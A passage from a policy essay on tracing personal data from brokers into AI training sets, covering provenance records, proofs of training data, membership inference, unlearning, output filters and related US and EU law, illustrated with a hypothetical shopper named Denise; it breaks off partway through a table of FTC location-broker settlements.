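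The provenance record also has to cover the models trained on the data. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes how a worker's correction can become a log entry, then part of a dataset, then part of a tuned model, and finally part of a smaller model that learns from the tuned one. A rule requiring companies to delete logs after 90 days has little effect on a model tuned on them in the second week. The paper recommends writing the record as each step runs and storing it separately from the data.

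*Attestream* (2026) describes a design close to this. The supplier registers a hash of each finished dataset, and supplier and buyer both sign a record of each delivery. The buyer then registers any model it makes, linking it to the delivery it used and any earlier model it built on. If the buyer passes the model to someone else, both sign again. The system keeps these records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. The buyer would struggle to deny receiving the data, but because only the buyer registers its models, it could train one without recording it.

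### One purchase history, three owners

Suppose a supermarket sells its loyalty-card records to a broker, which sells some of them to a model developer. The supermarket's customers agreed to let their data be used for advertising and AI training. The broker also holds location data from a weather app whose users agreed only to advertising.

| Dataset | Owner | Contents | Permitted uses | Denise's row |
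|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Supermarket | Purchases of 200,000 shoppers | Advertising, AI training | 48,113 |
| B1 | Broker | S1 joined to the app's locations, 150,000 people | Advertising | 9,027 |
| B2 | Broker | B1 without the locations | Advertising, AI training | 9,027 |
| D1 | Developer | A random tenth of B2, 15,000 people | AI training | 611 |

The merged file B1 may be used only for purposes that both sets of terms allow, so the broker may not sell it for training until it removes the locations. If the broker used Denise's weekday location to estimate her income, it has to remove that estimate too. Without a record of where each column came from, the broker could easily sell B1 unchanged, and the developer would have no way to notice.

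Denise asks the supermarket to delete her data. The supermarket tells the broker to delete row 48,113 of S1. The broker looks up that row, deletes row 9,027 from B1 and B2, and sends the developer the number 9,027. The developer finds that that row became row 611 of D1 and deletes it. Neither the supermarket nor the broker has to send her name, and the developer may never have known it.

This would fill two gaps in DROP, which cannot match rows stripped of identifiers and does not reach buyers that aren't brokers.

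However, the law gives the broker a reason to break this chain. Destroying the table that links row 9,027 to Denise would strengthen the broker's claim that the data is de-identified and no longer covered by privacy law, but the broker then couldn't pass on her deletion request. A company that keeps good records may have more duties than one that keeps none. A provenance law could remove the advantage of keeping no records by treating purchased data about individuals as personal information unless the seller can document its origin.

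### Merging, resampling and rewriting

A broker can merge records and still trace them if it stores the source of every entry. For example, Denise's profile wrongly includes a warranty card for the blood-glucose meter of her father, Donald Halvorsen. If the entry kept the card's row number and Donald asked the manufacturer to delete his data, the card could be traced to Denise's profile. Tracing fails if the broker combines the family into one household row with their average spending and discards the originals, because nobody could then subtract Denise's share.

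The developer can easily record resampling by saving the list of rows it drew for D1, or the random seed that produced the list, but it may forget to. If it saves neither and drops the row numbers, it knows only that there is a 10% chance that Denise is in D1. It could search for her purchases, since a year of shopping is close to unique, unless it had reduced each row to an age band, a city and a favourite product. Developers also repeat scarce examples to balance a dataset, so deleting one copy may leave several others.

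Synthetic rewriting causes more trouble. Suppose the developer asks a language model to write 15,000 invented shoppers, each from 20 random rows of D1. Denise's row would contribute to about 20 of them, and the developer could delete those. If 1.5% of the people in D1 asked for deletion, about the share of Californians who had used DROP by late November, the chance that an invented shopper draws on at least one of them is:

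1 − 0.985²⁰ ≈ 26%

The developer would have to discard a quarter of its synthetic dataset to honour 225 requests. It could reasonably argue that a shopper invented from 20 people's data is not personal information about any of them. If it instead trained a generator on all of D1, every invented shopper would depend on all 15,000 rows. The record could then list only D1 as the source, which would not help Denise.

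*OriginBlame* (2026), a system that traces training data to single records and tokens, has similar limits. Users cannot add its records to datasets they already have. It also links only raw data to final output, so it would have to be extended to follow every step between S1 and D1. Its developers used the records to choose text for a model to unlearn. This identified passages the model had memorised, but the information could still be extracted after unlearning.

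### Existing standards and audits

The web standards body W3C published a general format for provenance records in 2013, so the format is not the main obstacle. The standard, *PROV-DM*, describes the things, activities and people involved in producing data. Since 2018, AI researchers have urged dataset makers to publish datasheets explaining why they made a dataset, how they collected it and what it should be used for. Datasheets are usually prose, so a company cannot easily use them to block a forbidden sale automatically.

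The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, wrote a machine-readable standard for data provenance. Nineteen members, including Mastercard, Pfizer and Walmart, worked on the first version, which came out in July 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The standard covers details including a dataset's source, legal rights and intended use. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* describes eight core areas of metadata, the descriptive information attached to a dataset. IBM tried the standard in its process for approving new datasets for its AI teams, as it explains in *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024).

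The standards organisation OASIS has taken over the work. Its committee published a draft on 7 May 2026 and invited comments until 12 June (*Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026). OASIS's earlier *Call for Participation* gives the aim as consistent tagging "down to database, table, and column levels". Column tags would be enough to warn the broker about the weather app's locations in B1, but not to find Denise's record, which is a row. The standard is also voluntary, and the brokers with the weakest claim to their data have the least reason to adopt it.

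Audits show that licence terms often go missing even when nobody is hiding them. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced the sources, creators and licences of 1,858 datasets in 44 popular fine-tuning collections. People did the tracing with some help from software, guided by legal and AI experts. They found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets and that licence error rates exceeded 50%.

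The initiative's later audit, from December 2024, traced nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets back to their source material. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content carried a ban on commercial use. Another of its 2024 studies found that websites were quickly adding restrictions on AI crawlers, so a provenance record should store the terms in force on the day of collection. These audits concern copyright licences, and a correct licence would still not show whether the people described in a dataset had agreed to anything.

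Researchers can partly reconstruct a dataset's missing lineage. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes a group of AI agents that start with a recent dataset, identify the datasets it came from, and do the same for each of those. The agents cover only datasets released since 2020 on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data, so they could not trace a broker's private file.

### Proving what a model was trained on

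Even with a complete record for D1, the developer could train on something else. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way for an auditor to check. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes into one number. That number determines the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one character of one item would change both, so the developer can't train first and then invent a dataset to fit.
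2. During training, the developer saves regular copies of the parameters, called checkpoints.
3. The auditor receives the data, code and checkpoints, and recomputes the starting parameters and the order.
4. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of the data the developer says it has just used. The test subtracts the model's prediction error on a passage from its average error on text outside the training data. The difference normally peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the passage.
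5. The auditor retrains the model on a few suspicious segments and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints.

The main experiments used a small language model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. Checking 1% of the data would add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any retraining. Fake checkpoints made by averaging two real ones showed no peak, so the test detected them.

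Undeclared data is harder to catch, since the auditor cannot test for text they have never seen and can detect it only through its effect on the parameters. When the researchers added 5% undeclared computer code, about 25 million tokens, to one segment, the parameters changed noticeably more than usual, and retraining exposed the difference. If Denise's purchases took up 1,000 tokens, they would be one part in 25,000 of that addition. All 150,000 profiles in B2 would come to 150 million tokens, or 1.7% of the run if spread evenly, which is also a smaller share than the researchers tested. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, the share would be 0.0015%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions, and it doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

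Liu and Sharma (2026) criticise the 2023 tests for this weakness and offer a replacement in *Training Witnesses*. Their software writes a signed entry for every update of the parameters, containing a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the model before and after. Each entry depends on the previous one, so nobody can remove one later without breaking the chain. The software repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the declared data produces the declared result. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to memory use.

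An auditor can also check whether a particular piece of text is in the declared data. This would work for row 611 in its original wording, but not for a rewritten version, which has a different hash. The method can also miss small amounts of undeclared data. If the software repeats 1% of updates, a developer who hides data in a single update escapes detection 99% of the time. With 100 such updates the chance of escaping falls to 37%, and with 500 it is below 1%. The method is therefore much more likely to catch a large hidden dataset than one person's record. It also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with checking software that runs on its own machines.

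Zero-knowledge proofs give stronger guarantees but need more computation. They let a developer show that it trained a model correctly on a dataset it has committed to, without revealing anything else about the model or the dataset (*ZKBoost*, 2026). The commitment, like a hash, fixes the dataset's contents without revealing them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies fine-tuning as the natural place to start, because it can leave most of the model unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving for each update and less than a fifth of a second to check the final proof. A fine-tuning run of 10,000 updates would therefore need two to four days of proving.

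None of these methods can show that the declared origin is true. A hash of Denise's purchases is the same whether the broker bought the file lawfully or stole it. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which proposes another kind of proof, explicitly excludes attacks in which the developer forges or freely chooses the dataset. Akgül and colleagues commit to the licences along with the data, which proves only that nobody changed the licence entry afterwards.

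*ZKPROV* (2025) comes closer by tying a model to datasets with signed metadata. A hospital's signature on its own patient records would be good evidence of where they came from, but a broker's signature on a file assembled from dozens of suppliers would be much weaker evidence. A better system would have each supermarket or app developer sign the rows it sells, and have the broker keep those signatures with the rows.

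### Rules that already follow data past the first buyer

Two American laws already impose duties on companies that resell data. One is the Justice Department's bulk-data rule, *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025), which aims to keep sensitive data away from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It covers large quantities, such as the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices. The department's compliance guide, *Data Security Program*, describes the threat as foreign adversaries using commercial activities to exploit Americans' data.

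The Justice Department's rule restricts sales to any foreign buyer, even one in a friendly country. The seller must have contractual and reporting safeguards against onward transfer to the listed countries, according to the law firm briefing *New DOJ Restrictions on Cross Border Data Transactions Take Effect April 8*. If the seller learns of a suspected breach, it must report the date, the original deal and the contract clause (text of the rule on CustomsMobile). The department's model clause requires the buyer to tell the seller immediately if it suspects the data has reached a listed country. The department suggests that sellers have buyers certify their compliance periodically, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *What DOJ Expects From Bulk Data Transfer Compliance Program*.

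This rule does not require an American developer to sign anything when it buys Denise's records from an American broker. It restricts where data goes but not how a permitted buyer uses it. The required clause appears to bind only the first foreign buyer, so a German company that resold the data to a Swiss one would not have to impose the same terms. Still, a state could copy the mechanism by requiring contracts to ban use for AI training, as they now ban resale to certain countries, with the same duty to report breaches.

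Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, credit bureaus may supply a person's report only for purposes that the act lists, such as lending, insurance and employment. Buyers must identify themselves, state their purpose and certify that they will use the report for nothing else. A company that buys reports to resell them must tell the bureau who will use them and for what purpose. People can ask who has received their report in the past year. If a bureau deletes an item after a dispute, the person can have the bureau notify recent recipients.

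The act therefore covers purpose, transfers and, to some extent, deletion notices. Training a chatbot isn't on its list of purposes. But most brokers' marketing files fall outside the act, and it relies heavily on what buyers certify. In 2005 the broker ChoicePoint revealed that identity thieves had posed as legitimate businesses to buy records, and the FTC later said more than 163,000 people were affected.

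### Objections to compulsory records

Storing provenance records would be cheap, since 1,000 bytes for each of a billion rows comes to one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Documenting old datasets would cost far more in labour, and some of their history is probably lost. A law could avoid most of this cost by covering only data that changes hands after it takes effect. Proof of training is more expensive, since adding 19% to the time of a large run could cost millions of dollars. But companies can pass deletion notices down the chain without such proof, so a law could require records of purchased data and require proofs only in audits.

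Developers also object that records would reveal trade secrets, as xAI argues about California's much vaguer training-data summaries. A chain of deletion notices needs less disclosure than this objection implies, because each company has to know only the companies directly before and after it. A regulator could ask each company in turn. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests protecting secrets during an audit of a training run by giving the verifier only hashes and sending the data and model to a computing cluster that both sides trust and that cannot communicate with the outside world. Zero-knowledge proofs may help less than developers hope because, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, they do not hide the training process itself, which is often a trade secret.

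Fixed costs would burden small developers more than large ones. The Reason Foundation's *New York's stalled AI bill would have blurred the line* criticised a proposal for detailed data disclosure on these grounds, suggesting that such rules can become a deliberate barrier to entry. This is a fair objection to rules that make a start-up document every web page it uses. It is weaker for purchased personal data, because the seller could prepare the record and the start-up would only have to keep it. Exempting small companies altogether would be risky, since many training-data vendors are small.

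A provenance record could harm privacy because it links one person's data across several companies. OriginBlame stores contributors' names and email addresses, and its developers warn that someone could misuse it to target individuals. They suggest replacing those details with a hash and keeping an encrypted list elsewhere. Random row numbers would be safer than hashes of personal details, because nobody can work out a person's row number from their phone number or email address.

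False declarations are the hardest problem. A broker could write "consented" beside every row, and a developer could leave a dataset out of its records. If buyer and seller both signed a record of each sale, some lies would be easier to find. For example, if a supermarket recorded selling 200,000 rows and the broker attributed 250,000 to it, an auditor would know that 50,000 came from somewhere else. This check fails if both companies lie, or if the broker scraped the data, because then there is no seller to sign. Deterring the remaining lies would require penalties larger than the value of the data.

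### Bills that would require provenance or consent

New York's legislature has passed the *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act* (New York State Assembly, 2025). The Assembly approved it in June 2025 and the Senate on 4 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *A 6578*. The bill would require developers of generative AI for the public to publish a summary of their training data by 1 January 2027.

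The New York bill's twelve disclosure items, including those on purchased datasets and personal information, closely follow California's and ask for the same "high-level summary", although MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* describes them as more detailed. The bill has fewer exemptions. It leaves out California's exemption for security systems, so a public fraud-detection product that uses generative AI might have to disclose its sources. It does not require consent or a record that travels with the data. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto the bill, and there was no news of either by early December.

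Some of the most detailed proposals in Congress protect copyright owners. The CLEAR Act was introduced on 10 February 2026, according to AIP's *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting (CLEAR) Act of 2026* (2026). It would make developers notify the Register of Copyrights about protected works in their training data. Owners could sue developers that failed to do so, according to IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works in AI Training* (2026). Another bill would let copyright owners subpoena training records if they keep them confidential, according to PPC Land's *Congress introduces subpoena rights for AI trained content*. Denise does not own the copyright in the supermarket's list of her purchases, so neither bill would help her. Congress could give people whose data is in a dataset a similar right to obtain training records in confidence.

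Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in July 2025 that would let people sue companies that train AI on their personal data without clear, affirmative consent, according to the National Law Review's *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025). That December, Senator Marsha Blackburn announced a broader proposal that includes a similar right to sue. CFO Dive reports that it would also allow punitive damages.

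Biometric Update's *Senators move to block unauthorized use of PII in AI models* explains that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require a company that relied on consent to prove it. A developer that bought D1 would then need evidence that Denise had agreed, and would probably refuse to buy from a broker that couldn't supply it. The bill could create demand for provenance records without prescribing a format. It would be much harder to apply to web pages, because a developer cannot realistically get consent from everyone named on them. Industry groups also warn that the bill could disrupt how companies build AI. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

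## Finding and removing personal data in a trained model

Without a provenance record, the finished model may be the only evidence of its training data. Researchers can sometimes show that a developer used a large collection of documents, but rarely that it used one person's record. Removing a record from a trained model is also difficult.

### What a model memorises

A language model has memorised a passage if training made the model much more likely to produce it than similar text outside the training data. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce a memorised passage.

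To measure extraction, researchers usually give a model the start of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues with the same words. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that OLMo 3, an open model with public training data, reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in 1.28% of attempts. The rate was 0.2% for passages that occurred once in the training data and 2.8% for those that occurred at least ten times. For Comma, another open model, the rates were 0.9% and 48.5%, though only 26 of the passages tested occurred that often.

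*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that memorisation also increases with model size and prompt length. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training passages. These are averages, so little can be inferred from them about any one person. If twenty people-search sites publish a person's address, a model is more likely to memorise it than a purchase history that appears in one broker's file.

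A model can also predict the right words without having memorized them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave the OLMo 2 model 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 written after its training. It correctly completed 10-token endings for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so prediction could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. With 50-token endings, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and almost none of the later ones.

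Personal details are often short, so a model may get one right by guessing. A model that correctly places a woman named Halvorsen in Sacramento may have guessed the city, but her phone number would be much harder to guess. Even with the right area code, the model would have about a one in ten million chance of guessing the other seven digits.

Researchers check whether the personal details a model produces are real. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-J-6B, an older open model, by giving it a blank email header 5,000 times. On average, its replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron company emails in its training data. These emails are public and the model is old, so the result is a poor guide to how much current chatbots reveal.

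A model can memorise much more than anyone could extract. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later novel by the same author, published after the training data for Llama 3.1 70B was collected. They counted a passage of *The Da Vinci Code* as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage of the author's own prose in the later book. By this measure the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Failing to extract Denise's record would therefore not show that the developer had left it out of the training data.

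### Testing for a record that the model does not reveal

Membership inference tries to tell whether a record was in the training data without making the model reproduce it. A typical test has four steps:

1. The tester calculates how probable the record is according to the model.
2. The tester does the same with a reference model, trained on similar data without the record. The score is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, averaged over the record's tokens. This corrects for text that any model would find easy to predict.
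3. The tester calculates scores for similar records known to be absent from the training data.
4. The tester sets a threshold. For a false-positive rate of 1%, it is the score that only 1% of the absent records exceed. Any record that scores higher counts as a match.

The tester needs the model's probabilities for each token. Anyone can calculate these for a model they can download, but many commercial chatbots do not provide them.

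In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out how well tests can detect whether a record was in a model's training data. They measured the chance that a record from the training data scores higher than one that was absent, where 50% is no better than guessing. Under normal training conditions, the chance stayed below 70%. In one small model, it rose from 62% to 74% when the developer trained the model on the data twice instead of once.

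Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a more controlled experiment. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of a small OLMo 2 model, using the same data in the same order as the original developer. They also prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin toss. The developer's original model served as an almost ideal reference, which a real tester would not have.

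The test caught only 3.8% of documents inserted once, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Without a reference model, no method caught more than 1.6%. The test caught 79% of papers inserted eight times, though that figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

### False matches among a million people

Suppose a regulator tests records on a million Californians, 2,000 of whom were in a broker's file that the developer used for training. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test wrongly flags 9,980 of the other 998,000 people. If it detects 3.8% of the 2,000, it correctly flags 76. A flagged person would have less than a 1% chance of having been in the file.

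| People in the training data | Copies of each record | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 76 | 9,980 | 0.8% |
| 2,000 | 8 | 1,580 | 9,980 | 14% |
| 500,000 | 1 | 19,000 | 5,000 | 79% |

The last row looks better only because half of the people tested were in the data. A stricter threshold does not solve the problem. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test in the experiment caught 0.19% of inserted documents, so the regulator would find about four of the 2,000 people and wrongly flag 998 others.

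Banaei and colleagues tested papers, encyclopedia pages and forum posts, so results may differ for customer records. The test caught 52% of the short forum posts when its threshold was set using other posts from the same site. Purchase records are also short and repetitive, so they might be easier to detect than papers. But even if the test caught 52% of them, about nine in ten of the regulator's matches would be wrong.

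*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) instead proposes limiting the share of false matches on the final list. This protects developers from false accusations but may leave the list empty. When Banaei and colleagues set the limit at 5%, their basic test identified no documents, even when half of the candidates had been in the training data.

Testing a whole collection is much easier, because small effects add up. In the same experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect the inserted documents 80% of the time. A supermarket could therefore have a realistic chance of showing that a developer trained on its customer file, even if Denise could not show that the file included her.

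The supermarket would need to compare its records with similar ones that it knew the developer had not used. When researchers inserted some scientific papers into a model's training data, the model also assigned higher probability to other papers, including ones they had left out. This increase was larger than the extra increase from inserting a particular paper. Without a close comparison, the supermarket might show only that the developer had trained on some shopping data.

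Near-copies cause a similar problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested news articles that were not in a model's training data but had slightly different versions there. A test designed to have a 1% false-positive rate flagged 99.7% of these articles. Brokers buy from each other and hold many of the same facts, so a match on Denise's profile from one broker could come from another broker's version. A match would be good evidence that the developer trained on something very similar, but not that it bought the first broker's file.

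### Why a match does not prove use

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can calculate a membership inference test's false-positive rate on a commercial model. A tester would need to know how the model would treat Denise's record if the developer had trained it on everything except that record. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data and cannot afford to retrain the model many times.

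Testers can compare the tested records with records created after training, which are certainly absent from the training data but may differ in other ways, such as mentioning newer products. Choosing absent records that look more like the tested ones reduces this problem but makes the test less sensitive. Unpublished drafts of a document are not a safe comparison either, because the published version may have influenced other pages in the training data.

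Cooper and colleagues are more optimistic about matched comparisons. They accept that a perfect match may not exist, but think testers can still make a useful claim if they say what they compared. The disagreement is mainly about how good a comparison has to be. A loose match may be enough to decide which developer to investigate, but it is weak evidence for fining one.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem:

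- **Random markers.** The data's owner adds a randomly chosen detail before releasing the data, then checks whether the model finds it more probable than the alternatives.
- **Watermarks.** The owner makes a hidden statistical change to the data that a later test can detect.
- **Long verbatim output.** The model reproduces so much of the data that chance is not a plausible explanation.

Suppose the supermarket adds an invented shopper with a random nine-digit loyalty number to the file it sells to a broker. There are a billion possible numbers. If a model ranks the real one among its 1,000 most probable, the chance of this happening by luck is at most one in a million:

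1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.000001

The calculation requires no other information about the training data, as long as the supermarket chose the number at random and kept it out of everything else the developer might have used. If the supermarket gave each buyer a different invented shopper, a match could also show which buyer's copy reached the developer. Denise could do something similar by giving every shop a different, randomly generated email address.

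Markers only work if someone adds them before the data is sold, and a single marker may leave too faint a trace to detect. Brokers might also discard a marker such as an invented shopper when they match records. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes a marker system that did well in 36,000 simulated trials but had not yet been tested on real models.

Long verbatim output is less useful to people in a broker's file than to novelists as evidence that a model was trained on their data, because broker records are short. A correct phone number might be convincing evidence, provided the number was not on the web and the AI product had not looked it up.

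### Removing the data

The only sure way to remove a record's influence is to retrain the model without that record. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls this the gold standard, but one that requires too much computation for modern language models. The final training run of a leading model can cost tens of millions of dollars or more, which is too expensive to repeat for each removal request.

A developer could divide its data into 20 parts, train a model on each and combine their answers. It would then have to retrain only one model to remove one record. But 20 smaller models usually perform worse than one large one, and a hundred removal requests spread at random would probably affect all of them.

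Retraining is much more practical for small models. A company that fine-tuned a downloaded model on a broker's profiles can delete some of the profiles and repeat the fine-tuning without repeating the expensive pretraining. Refitting an insurer's pricing model costs even less.

For a large model, the developer can use approximate unlearning, which changes the existing parameters. A common method reverses ordinary training so that each adjustment makes the unwanted text less probable. Because this can damage the model's general abilities, the developer also continues normal training on other data. Further ordinary training alone is not a reliable substitute. Banaei and colleagues found that 89% of the average effect of inserting a document remained after the developer's full process for turning the model into a chatbot.

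Unlearning is easiest to judge when researchers can compare the result with a model trained without the data. In a test called TOFU, they fine-tune a model on facts about invented authors, make it unlearn some of those facts, and compare it with a model that was never trained on them. In practice, developers usually have no such model, since training one would make unlearning unnecessary.

Information supposedly removed from a model can come back. *Unlearning What Matters* notes that researchers tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from a model, but later analysis found traces of it. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model can pass a standard test and still reveal the information when someone rewords the question or asks it to play a role.

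Some tests also look only at the model's most likely answer. Suppose unlearning cuts the chance that a chatbot gives Denise's phone number from 90% to 1%. Its most likely answer would now be something else, so it would seem to have forgotten her number. But the chance that the number appears at least once in 300 independent answers is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of unlearning research, concludes that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness, and lists guarantees of forgetting as an unsolved problem. Unlearning can make a model less likely to disclose personal data, but developers should not describe it as deletion without stronger evidence than a few test questions.

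Output filters are cheaper and faster than removing data from the model itself. They check each answer before the user sees it and block any personal details on a list. OpenAI, for example, lets people ask it to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's answers. The filter has to recognise the person, so the company must keep some of the information it is supposed to suppress. It could store phone numbers as hashes rather than as plain text. Blocking a person's name would also block answers about anyone who shares it.

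A filter leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Someone who downloads the model can run it without the filter, and a company that uses the model to score customers may still benefit from what the model learned from their records.

### When the law treats a model as personal information

Under California's AB 1008, personal information can exist in AI systems. The law has applied since January 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*. An earlier draft was more direct and listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The draft also excluded data collected by mass scraping of websites from what counts as publicly available. If that exclusion had survived, many web pages used for training would have lost their exemption from the CCPA.

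By July 2024 the bill referred to AI "systems" instead. Francis, Do and Gray point out in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that a system can include the software around a model, such as its filters, and that the law does not define the word. A filter might satisfy a deletion request if personal information is only in the system's output, but it might not if the information is also in the model. In that case, anyone who buys the model might also have the same duties as someone who buys a database of personal information.

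The Assembly's analysis of the bill suggests four ways to comply with a deletion request:

- filtering the system's inputs and outputs
- leaving the person's information out of the training data
- fine-tuning the model so that it does not output the information
- changing the model's parameters directly

The analysis does not make the choice clear, because leaving data out of the next training run does not change the current model. But it suggests that legislators cared mostly about the output users receive from a system.

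While the bill was before the Legislature, CalPrivacy's staff wrote that the CCPA already covered personal information in AI systems, so people could ask to see, correct or delete it (Mahoney, 2024, *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*). CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, asked the governor to veto the bill, calling this treatment of AI systems "inaccurate and misleading". It had a fair point about the missing definition, but a company whose chatbot can be made to reveal a private phone number cannot credibly deny that its system contains the number.

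AB 1008 does not help Denise much if the developer got her record from a broker, because her deletion rights do not apply to a developer that bought it. She may have a better claim to correction, which does not have this limit. If a chatbot wrongly tells people that she has diabetes, she could ask the developer to correct this.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data, because training turns text into general mathematical patterns. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected this as a general rule five months later. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

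A model is anonymous only if the risks of someone extracting personal data directly from it and of personal data appearing in its answers to users, even by accident, are both insignificant for everyone whose data the developer used. To assess these risks, regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to provide information about the people in its training data, or to imitate a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

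This standard depends on how easily someone could extract personal data from a model, as well as on whether the model memorised it. If extracting a record would take billions of attempts, a regulator could reasonably treat the risk as insignificant. That judgement might change if the developer published the parameters, because outsiders could then study them directly and run the model without filters. The EDPB expects developers to document their tests, and it warns that resisting known attacks does not show that a model would resist others.

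If a model contains personal data, the GDPR applies. The developer needs a legal basis, and people can ask for their data to be erased under certain conditions, whether it came from them or from a broker. A company that deploys somebody else's model should check where the developer got its data and whether it did so lawfully. If the developer used data unlawfully but made the model truly anonymous before deployment, the GDPR would not apply to the model's later operation. Regulators could still act against the original training, and they can order a company to erase a model.

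### What deletion can mean after training

A developer that receives a valid deletion request can delete the record from its stored datasets so that later models do not train on it. It can also filter the current model's answers until a new model is released, and retrain any small model that relies heavily on the record. A law could set a short deadline for the filter and require the developer to leave the record out of its next training run. This would fall short of full deletion, but developers could comply without abandoning a model for each request.

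Ideally, deletion requests would arrive before training. The EDPB suggests that developers wait for a reasonable period between collecting data and using it, and offer an unconditional opt-out before training starts. A developer that bought a broker's file could wait 90 days, which is long enough for the broker to complete a cycle of DROP requests, then ask for an updated file and train on that. The updated file would leave out the people the broker had matched and removed in the meantime.

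Denise still could not check most of this herself. She could ask the chatbot for her phone number, but a test that misses 96% of the records in a model's training data cannot show that hers is gone. A regulator could check more reliably by searching the developer's stored datasets and comparing them with the data used in the next training run.

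## Enforcement against brokers and orders to delete models

Regulators can demand a company's contracts, invoices and training logs, which neither Denise nor an outside researcher can see. Since 2024, regulators have acted against more than 20 data brokers, mostly for selling location data or failing to register. The FTC has also ordered several companies to destroy models built from improperly obtained data. However, regulators do not appear to have traced personal data from a broker to a generative AI developer in any public case.

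### Federal cases against location brokers

The FTC can act against unfair business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. In its cases against location brokers, the FTC argues that records of visits to clinics, shelters or places of worship can expose people to stigma, stalking or violence. People cannot avoid this risk because they don't know about the sales.

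The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to defend this argument in court against Kochava, an Idaho broker it sued in August 2022 for allegedly selling location data from hundreds of millions of mobile devices. Kochava had refused to sign a settlement because the draft did not clearly define "sensitive location data", and it had sued the FTC first, according to AdExchanger's *The FTC Bars Kochava From Selling Sensitive Data Without Consent*. Its objection had some merit, since a company can't reliably filter out sensitive places without a definition of them.

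Judge Lynn Winmill dismissed the FTC's complaint against Kochava in May 2023, according to White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data*. He found that the FTC had not adequately alleged a "significant risk" of concrete harm, but he let it amend the complaint. In February 2024 he allowed the amended complaint to proceed, accepting that the sales of location data could plausibly lead other people to cause harm and that a serious invasion of privacy could itself be a substantial injury.

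The theory that an invasion of privacy is itself an injury matters more for AI training, because people whose records went into a model may never be able to show any other harm. But the case settled before trial, so the FTC never had to prove its allegations, and no appeals court ruled on either theory.

Meanwhile, four other groups of location brokers had settled with the FTC:

| Broker | Settlement announced | What the FTC alleged |
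|---|---|---|
| X-Mode, later Outlogic | January 2024 | Sold raw location data that could reveal visits to sensitive places, and failed to honour some opt-outs |
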